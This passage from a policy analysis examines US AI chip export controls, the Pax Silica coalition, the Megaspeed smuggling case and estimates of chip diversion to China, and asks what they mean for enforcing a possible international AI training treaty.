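Helberg presents the club as protection against countries that exploit their control of supplies. When India signed in February 2026, he said, "we say no to weaponised dependency" (Central Chronicle's *US says ‘Pax Silica’ declaration rejects weaponised dependency*). The main worry is China, which dominates the processing of many critical minerals. A country that depends on Chinese minerals would be more secure with more suppliers, even if it got no additional chips.

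Critics think members are exchanging one dependence for another. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) cites a Euronews report that France has called the project an attempt to "colonize Europe". In the same article, Fudan University professor Ding Chun warns that Europe could face American legal restrictions on chips and have to buy more American products. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in discouraging European governments from joining. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026), from another state newspaper, called the San Francisco signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicizing and blockading the supply chain.

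The European Commission answers that the declaration is a political statement that is not legally binding and will not interfere with the EU's own decisions, as Tao also reports. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) argues that international cooperation will help the EU achieve "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology.

The Commission is right about the law, since the United States gains no new authority over members. But a country can still become dependent by building its data centers around American chips and software. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Pax Silica is partly a way to promote American technology abroad, and notes that others see it as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

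A treaty coalition would want to use this dependence. If the United States threatened to stop chip sales to a member that exceeded a training limit, that member could fairly complain that it had joined to escape such threats. The coalition could answer this better if the limit also applied to American companies and if several governments, rather than Washington alone, decided when to withhold chips.

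### Why fast growth says little about an AI treaty

Pax Silica gained its 27 members in under eight months. A government could join without changing its laws, opening its data centers or giving up trade with China, so even a small chance of investment or American goodwill could make joining worthwhile.

Concrete projects have caused more conflict. In the Philippines, the United States plans to help develop a 4,000-acre industrial zone for chips and other electronics. Joshua Bingcang, head of the Philippine agency responsible for the land, said in May 2026 that Washington had asked for American law to apply there and for diplomatic immunity for its staff. He said his government had refused. Helberg denied asking for immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. Farmers' groups opposed the loss of land, and protesters marched against the project in November. In the Netherlands,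 officials and companies worried that closer cooperation would mean more limits on ASML's sales to China.

Agreements with demanding terms can also gain members quickly, as the Montreal Protocol did, but its members could switch to substitutes for CFCs. Pax Silica members want more AI, and an AI treaty would require some of them to give up the most advanced kind.

Pax Silica also does not show whether an offer of chips can win members, because the United States neither guarantees chips to states that join nor refuses them to states that stay out. A test would make chip sales depend on accepting inspections and a limit on training. G42's concessions in 2023 and 2024 are better evidence that a government will change its conduct for chips, though G42 gave up Chinese partners and not AI development.

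Pax Silica could still save a treaty coalition some work. Officials from the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands already meet there, and Taiwan attends as a guest. They could use these meetings to negotiate common export rules. Each government would then have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make, which joining Pax Silica did not require.

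## American chip licensing by country, 2025 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the export rules for American AI chips. In January 2025 the bureau published a system of limits for nearly every country, then dropped it before companies had to comply. A narrower rule followed in November 2026 and includes a threat to punish governments that let companies evade it. This threat is the measure now in force that most resembles the pressure a treaty coalition would put on an AI haven.

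### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan, and many go to other countries without passing through the United States. American export law still covers them because of the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to a product made abroad if its maker produced it directly with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology. It covers practically every advanced accelerator because chip designers depend on software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and advanced factories use machines from American firms such as Applied Materials.

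The United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped shipping chips to Huawei that September, although neither company is American. The United States added a version for AI chips in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended that version to many more destinations, and according to Morrison Foerster it now covers shipments to any country. Most sales still need no license, but the bureau can require one by changing its list of countries, regardless of where the chip was made.

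TSMC obeys American export law, even though Taiwanese courts have no duty to enforce it, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security could cut off the American machines, spare parts and software it needs. The bureau makes allowances for governments that cooperate. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American controls over foreign chipmaking equipment but exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls.

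The United States could stop TSMC from supplying a haven even if Taiwan did not sign the treaty, which would help a coalition with the problem of Taiwan's status. The coalition would lose that power if the United States left.

The United States also claims authority over some Chinese chips. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend processors might be breaking American law, because Huawei had probably used American tools to design or make them. A state outside the treaty that bought these processors would have little to fear from the warning unless it also wanted American goods.

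### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule as aiming to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors and to supply large clusters of chips to buyers and countries that accept security measures. Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule.

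| Tier | Countries | Terms for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain and Germany | No cap |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Brazil and the UAE | A license for most orders, and a cap on each country's total |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Refusal in nearly all cases |

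Even first-tier buyers had to promise, for some purchases, not to transfer or rent the chips outside the tier, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. The bureau had to see that promise before the first shipment if the order exceeded 253 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

TPP is the bureau's measure of a chip's power. It multiplies the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

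990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The promise therefore had to reach the bureau in advance for orders above about 16,000 H100s. The cap for a second-tier country was 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027 combined:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Each buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and these orders did not count toward its country's cap. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double that cap from about 50,000 H100s to about 100,000.

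The bureau would also approve some data center operators in advance, so they wouldn't need a license for each shipment. An approved company with headquarters in the first tier could build in many second-tier countries if it kept at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the first tier and no more than 7 percent in any single second-tier country. An approved company from the second tier could install up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

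### What a country could train under the cap

The cap was far above the amount of computing that the draft treaties would try to control. Suppose a country put all 50,000 H100s in one cluster. At 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day each, in 60 days they could perform:

50,000 × 3.4 × 10^19 × 60 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

The table applies the same assumptions to the other limits in the rule.

| Limit | H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
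|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders in a year | 1,700 | 17 days | Nearly 5 years |
| Country cap | 50,000 | 14 hours | 59 days |
| Country cap with a security agreement | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| One approved second-tier operator, end of 2027 | 320,000 | 2 hours | 9 days |

These are the fastest possible times, since a country would normally divide its chips among many companies and uses. Even so, one company using only chips that needed no license could have exceeded the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty within three weeks.

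The AI Diffusion Rule also required licenses to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The bureau would have restricted exports of models of this size while allowing most countries enough chips to train one in two months.

A cap of 50,000 chips over three years makes more sense if the goal was to keep most of the world's computing power in the United States and allied countries. The leading clusters were growing so fast that a country limited to that number would have fallen steadily further behind. A treaty coalition that wanted to prevent particular training runs would need either a much lower cap or inspectors in the data centers.

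### Objections and repeal

Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule as soon as it appeared. Microsoft accepted much of the rule's security policy but asked the new administration to remove the caps. Microsoft argued that customers in countries such as Poland, Switzerland and India would doubt whether they could get enough American chips and would turn to Chinese suppliers. European officials objected because the rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the second tier, although the EU is a single market.

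Allies had good reason to resent the tiers. Poland, which hosts American troops, had the same cap as countries with few ties to Washington. A treaty could avoid some of this resentment by grouping countries by whether they accept its rules, as the Montreal Protocol did. A government could then change its group by accepting the rules.

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Most of the requirements were due to begin two days later. That week Trump announced the Abu Dhabi campus. The UAE was reportedly set to receive 500,000 chips a year, ten times the number of H100s the cap would have allowed over three years.

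The bureau never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many governments would have signed security agreements to double their caps. The offer would have been a useful test of conditional access because it was open to many countries on similar terms.

The bureau did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster, this left companies unsure whether the parts that restated older guidance were still valid. One question was whether a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad needed a license. The bureau confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did, but Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without one. Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap.

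### The 2026 drafts: chips in return for investment

In March 2026, press reports described a draft replacement that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to almost any country, with stricter requirements for larger orders. Orders of up to about 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have received a simple review. Larger clusters would have needed approval in advance, and the buyer might have had to accept site visits. If one company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s in a single country, that country's government would have had to make security promises and invest in American AI.

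A GB300 has a little over twice the computing power of an H100. About two weeks of training on 1,000 GB300s could reach 10^24 FLOP, and about a week on 200,000 could reach 10^26 FLOP. A government could therefore have hosted a very large training run before the draft required anything from it.

The demand for investment followed the pattern of the UAE deal. It would have favored rich states, which could invest enough to exceed a limit that poorer ones had to obey. It would also have made chip sales harder to use as leverage for a treaty, because the supplier would lose investment whenever it refused a large sale. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later that month.

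### Licenses for five countries

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced it. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication on November 19, but the public can still comment until January 19, 2027.

Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The bureau considers diversion unusually likely there. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. There is no cap on the number of chips.

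Companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, do not need these licenses if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Google can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there has to apply for one. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) notes that this could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand.

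Excluding American companies is reasonable if the danger is that chips will end up in China, because the bureau can punish those companies more easily. In an AI treaty, the same exclusion would be a serious gap, because a developer could carry out a forbidden training run as easily in an American-owned data center abroad as in any other. A coalition would therefore have to apply its limits to the supplier countries' own companies.

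The bureau also tightened its checks on factories and packaging companies that make advanced chips for designers in countries that face a license requirement. Without such checks, a company in one of those countries could design its own accelerator and have a foreign factory make it, instead of buying from Nvidia.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The bureau stated in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was outside its export rules, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. So a Chinese company that could not import an accelerator could legally rent one in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for buyers who face controls on physical chips.

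In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November rule instead controls the chips a data center uses and makes a license depend on who will rent them.

A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center in any country will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The bureau will decide applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

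Dividing by the TPP of an H100 gives the size of the threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This many H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, but they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold would therefore stop a Chinese developer from renting enough chips in one place for a frontier training run, but the developer could still complete a run that the MIRI draft would ban. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau adds up the chips in data centers that share work and data as a single system, so an operator cannot stay under the limit just by spreading one cluster over several buildings. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, though these would be more useful for experiments than for one large training run.

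The control also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data center that bought its chips for local customers must get a license if it later rents too much computing power to Chinese customers, even if its current owner had no part in the original sale. The requirement covers American chips in servers made elsewhere. Data centers that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

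The bureau has extended its legal authority to chips already in a country, but it still enforces that authority mainly by cutting off new supplies. That penalty would matter more to a company that plans to keep buying chips than to one that has all it needs.

A treaty coalition could copy this system by requiring licenses for computing power rented to developers from non-member states. As in the UAE, though, checks on customers would not reveal what those customers were training.

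### The warning to countries that tolerate evasion

The most unusual part of the rule concerns foreign governments. The Commerce Department promises to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and to consider several responses:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the American export control system
- blacklisting, or a temporary export ban, for the foreign companies and people involved

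Import restrictions could be the most painful measure. Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore sell large amounts of electronics to the United States, and even a government that cared little about AI would want to protect those sales. A similar threat to its electronics exports seems to have helped persuade South Korea to join the Montreal Protocol. Lowering a country's export-control status, the reverse of the UAE's promotion in July 2026, could make many other American goods harder for it to buy.

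The warning holds governments responsible for what companies do on their territory. A coalition would need the same principle against an AI haven, because a haven may only be leaving a developer alone. The target also does not have to sign anything. The MIRI draft's penalties against non-members need justification under international law, whereas the United States can close its own market and refuse licenses without a treaty. It could probably act quickly on its threat to require new chip licenses, since the commerce secretary can already add countries to the list of five.

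But governments would learn little from the rule's summary about how to avoid punishment. It gives no test for whether a government tolerates evasion, no period for correcting the problem and no conditions for lifting a penalty. The department also commits only to "consider" the responses. A nervous government might do more than necessary to be safe. Another might conclude that the outcome will depend on its relations with Washington, especially after the UAE won better terms partly through investment and help in a war. The Montreal Protocol was clearer, because it let non-members keep trading if they proved that they obeyed the treaty's limits.

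The rule also differs in purpose. Like the conditions on the UAE, it is aimed mainly at China and sets no general limit on training. The warning is therefore a precedent only for the methods a coalition might use.

### How the affected governments responded

Malaysia had the most to lose because, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. Two days after the announcement, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data center operators should comply and that Malaysia would inform all 117 approved projects once it knew the exact requirements. He said he had received no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips and wanted to see shipping documents before accusing anyone.

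The next day a deputy minister announced a review of chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). On November 24 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related firms. Malaysia then had its investment agency tell data centers not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies.

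Malaysia had started before the warning, so the warning cannot account for all of this. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported on November 12, four days before the rule, that the government was considering a law to monitor how data centers use high-performance chips. The Megaspeed affair had already brought scrutiny, and Malaysian officials probably expected some American response.

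On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told Trump the same, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Under the condition he described, American companies could export chips they made in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule instead limits chips entering Malaysia, so he may have been talking partly about separate trade negotiations.

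Anwar's position makes sense given who invests in Malaysia. In the first nine months of 2026, the United States was its largest foreign investor with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Malaysia can accept rules that protect American investment as long as they do not drive away Chinese investment. A coalition that included both the United States and China would not force Malaysia to choose between them.

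Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could help American officials check how companies there use their chips and would act against firms that used the country to evade controls. But Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). Two Singaporean ministries said they were also discussing the scope of the rule with American officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). The two governments soon agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). If those talks produce clear conditions for getting chips, they will supply part of what the warning lacks.

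Thailand seemed less worried. Its central bank expected US AI chip curbs to have a limited effect on the country, though it attached conditions to that forecast, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026).

Private lenders reacted faster than most officials. By November 13, before the bureau had published anything, banking executives said about half of all financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Mustaffa quotes a property consultant who expected trouble for projects that depend on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never open.

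This suggests that a coalition could discourage large data centers in a haven without stopping any shipments, because few lenders will finance a building that may never get chips. This approach would work less well against a rich state that pays for its own data centers, or against a project with a few hundred chips that needs no bank loan.

### Whether the bureau can enforce the rule

The bureau is small for the amount of work it has taken on. In 2025 it had a budget of about $190 million and one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects. The license requirement for the five countries makes suppliers get approval before they ship, but someone still has to check whether the chips stay where the license says.

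The control on rented chips is harder to check, because counting servers does not show who uses them, and a Chinese customer can rent through a company registered elsewhere. The rule requires data centers, factories and exporters to investigate who owns their customers. A supplier breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, so prosecutors have to prove what the supplier knew. Under American export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable.

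Sales records don't reliably show where chips are. Tham cites 2025 figures in which Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there. Wong said that sellers ship most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore directly to other countries.

Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. The bureau's staff will still have to interpret the rule and decide on the licenses. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies open to challenge, so operators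 may contest penalties for deals they made before November.

Inspections do not always settle a case. American officials checked goods and documents at Megaspeed's Singapore site in June 2025, but the United States did not blacklist the company until 17 months later.

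## Megaspeed and chip smuggling through Southeast Asia

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The United States blacklisted it in November 2026. Between 2023 and late 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia later located about 86,000 of them, and nobody has publicly accounted for the rest. A treaty coalition would rely on the same sellers, customs offices and inspectors to keep chips out of an AI haven.

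### How Megaspeed got its chips

Megaspeed began in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with ties to state-backed investors, split off its Singapore operation, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. That October, the United States extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, to a newly incorporated Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

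McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes how Megaspeed acquired its chips, relying largely on New York Times reporting. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. But the Chinese technology company Alibaba committed to be its anchor customer, the large early client whose contract helps a new firm borrow. Megaspeed then raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips, which suppliers shipped without a license because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. An October 2025 letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office put the purchases at nearly 2 percent of the chip designer's worldwide data center sales in the previous year.

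Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally until the November 2026 rule, so Alibaba's business does not prove smuggling. Critics suspect that Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese company, in which case its suppliers needed licenses even for chips that never left Malaysia. They separately suspect that it sent chips on to China, which would have been illegal no matter who owned it.

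### What Nvidia admits and what remains unknown

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site. The Department of Justice (2026), which now leads a criminal investigation, published these dates in a joint statement with the Commerce Department.

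Nvidia stresses that it acted voluntarily. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that by then the government had not blacklisted Megaspeed or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a license to supply a particular customer.

Nvidia's ban also left other sellers free to supply Megaspeed. McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Aivres could buy chips without a license because American controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. A treaty coalition would have to warn every seller and reseller about a suspect buyer at the same time, or the buyer could change suppliers.

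Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees in private on December 1, 2026, and from the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares his written statements. In the first, he said that as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not sent chips on to China. In the second, he wrote only that he had not believed it was doing so, which could be true even if investigators prove diversion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged to the senators that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

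| Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smugglers take Nvidia chips into China | Huang admits this. |
| Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 | Nvidia and the Justice Department agree. |
| Other suppliers continued to sell to Megaspeed | Press reports say so. |
| Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese company | Critics suspect it, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | Investigators suspect it, and Megaspeed denies it. |
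| How many chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed | Huang told the House he did not know or could not recall. |
| Where the other 50,000 chips are | Unknown. |

Megaspeed may have kept some of the 50,000 chips. Senator Cotton's letter mentions near-empty offices, but also a Malaysian data center where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes.

The rule blacklisting Megaspeed cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the seven listed firms, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business", The Straits Times reported in *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).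 EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of November 11. Later that month, Liang (2026) wrote in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that the American and Singaporean investigations were continuing.

### What prosecutors have charged

Other cases have reached the courts. The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since Donald Trump returned to office. The table draws on Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026), the research paper *5G CATS* (2026), and chip counts from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

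| Case | Quantity | Transit countries | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | Singapore, Malaysia | Charges against two people |
| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, and 50 H200s that agents stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | Four arrests |
| Hao Global, Texas, 2025 | $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported, with 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Singapore | A plea agreement |
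| Supermicro staff, 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a go-between, which sent at least $510 million of them to China | Unnamed, in Southeast Asia | Charges against three men |
| Earthmade Computer, California, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia, Singapore | The owner's arrest |

Most of these cases are still only alleged. They follow a similar pattern, in which a company buys chips by misrepresenting who will use them and a broker in Southeast Asia sends them on.

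*5G CATS* notes that investigators usually worked this out months or years later, from shipping and payment records. In the Los Angeles case, the alleged exports had run for almost three years. Discovery this late may be soon enough to punish a smuggler, but a haven could finish a forbidden training run in the meantime.

Fines fall mainly on established companies. Fortune (2026) reported nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the 12 months to May for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. Two American suppliers, Applied Materials and Cadence, accounted for about $350 million of that, and neither sells AI chips. Hao Global was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to the local US attorney. Fines would do little to deter a company like that, so a coalition would have to rely on prison sentences for the people involved and better checks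 by sellers.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's April 2026 report has the most detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

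Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways:

1. **Diversion.** It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for allegations that might be false and raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The median assumption was that investigators had detected a quarter of the total. This gave a median of about 530,000.
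2. **Resale.** It multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gave about 700,000.

It ran simulations that drew a random value for each uncertain number, then combined the two results with more weight on the first.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate. If all 282,000 alleged chips were diverted, and they were only a quarter of the total, then 1.1 million chips were diverted overall. Epoch AI's estimate is lower because it doubts some of the allegations, especially those about Megaspeed. It allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips having reached China.

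The evidence is also concentrated in two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which together account for about 252,000 of the 282,000, or nearly 90 percent. If Megaspeed sent nothing to China, the alleged total would fall to about 171,000.

Trade statistics are separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this September 2026 finding as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would be roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way.

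In an earlier estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000. Epoch AI puts it at 169,000. It estimates that the computing power smuggled tripled in 2025, partly because newer chips are more powerful and partly because the United States restricted the H20, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to use the black market.

### From leaked chips to a working cluster

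The table shows how long the chips from each leak would take if someone gathered them all in one well-connected cluster. It assumes that each H100 performs 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

| Leak | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | 126 | Nearly 8 months | More than 60 years |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 17 days | 4.5 years |
| Supermicro servers said to have reached China | About 29,000 | 1 day | 100 days |
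| Chips Megaspeed imported but Nvidia did not locate | About 111,000 | 6 hours | 26 days |
| Epoch AI's median for all smuggling | 660,000 | 1 hour | 4 to 5 days |

The last row could not happen in practice, because those chips belong to many owners. Much of the Chinese black market is small-scale. In 2024, reporters found between 70 and 100 dealers, many of whom sold dozens of chips a month. Some handled orders of 200 or 300, and one described an order of 2,000. Epoch AI says Chinese-made chips are similarly spread among many developers, which makes them harder to use for the largest training runs.

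To turn scattered chips into a cluster, someone must install them in compatible servers, connect the servers with a fast network, power and cool them, and replace the parts that fail. Mixing chip generations makes this harder because the slowest chips can hold up the others. If a badly matched cluster reached only 20 percent of its maximum speed instead of 40, the haven would need 700 H100s for the twelve-week run to 10^24 FLOP.

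Even 700 chips is not many. The Wire China reports that Hao Global's first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard connects up to eight processors, so the shipment may have contained 480 H100s, already grouped in eights. At full efficiency, they could reach the MIRI ceiling in about two months.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 35,000 H100s for twelve weeks. That is more than the Supermicro defendants' go-between is specifically said to have sent to China, and a buyer who relied on orders of 300 would have to place more than a hundred. Large orders attract attention. Epoch AI notes that one Chinese order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was big enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia.

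A front company could avoid most of this work. Megaspeed ordered complete servers and put many of them in Malaysian data centers, ready to use. If a similar company did the same in a country that later became a haven, the country would already have working clusters without anyone needing to smuggle in chips.

### Whether smugglers would supply a small state

China is unusually easy to supply with smuggled chips. Its companies want enough of them to support an industry of brokers, and dealers may charge 1.5 to 2 times the original price. Dealers can advertise because selling the controlled chips is legal inside China. China and Malaysia also trade so many electronics that a few more servers are hard to notice.

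Unlike China, a small state outside a treaty might have only one buyer, no established dealers, and a handful of airports and large data centers for foreign intelligence agencies to watch. Smuggling into China is therefore weak evidence about whether such a state could obtain 35,000 chips. A small country would also struggle to hide the power supply for a cluster of that size.

But a state outside the treaty might need very few chips. The 350 H100s that could perform 10^24 FLOP in twelve weeks are about 1/1,900 of the computing capacity that Epoch AI thinks has reached China. They cost about $11 million at 2025 prices, so a government could offer smugglers ten times that and still spend less than it would on a few modern fighter jets. Its own customs officers would help the shipment through. Epoch AI points out that investigators who catch a repeat offender often uncover earlier shipments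 too. A state that bought only once would leave them less to find.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) compares the chip trade with the trade in spyware, which brokers and resellers have helped to spread despite regional export controls. Many buyers of spyware are small governments, so brokers are clearly willing to serve them. However, brokers can deliver spyware over the internet, whereas they have to move servers through a port.

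If China joined the coalition, smugglers would lose their largest market, but hundreds of thousands of unregistered chips would remain in Chinese companies and warehouses. Some owners might prefer to sell them abroad rather than hand them over. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to monitor repair shops and informal dealers, and to run undercover operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers.

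Smuggling alone would probably not give a closely watched small state enough chips for a training run at the 10^26 FLOP ceiling. If the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, a coalition should assume that a determined government could eventually get enough chips to reach it.

### Registries, inspections and return requests

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews checks that governments could introduce within about a year. It suggests using cheap checks widely and sending inspectors where something looks wrong.

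Physical inspection is among the most effective methods, but it takes many staff. Inspectors need a list of the chips that should be at a site and must check that the machines are real. Prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants showed inspectors dummy servers after sending the working ones to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether equipment works and using cryptography to verify the identity of powered-on chips. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing video.

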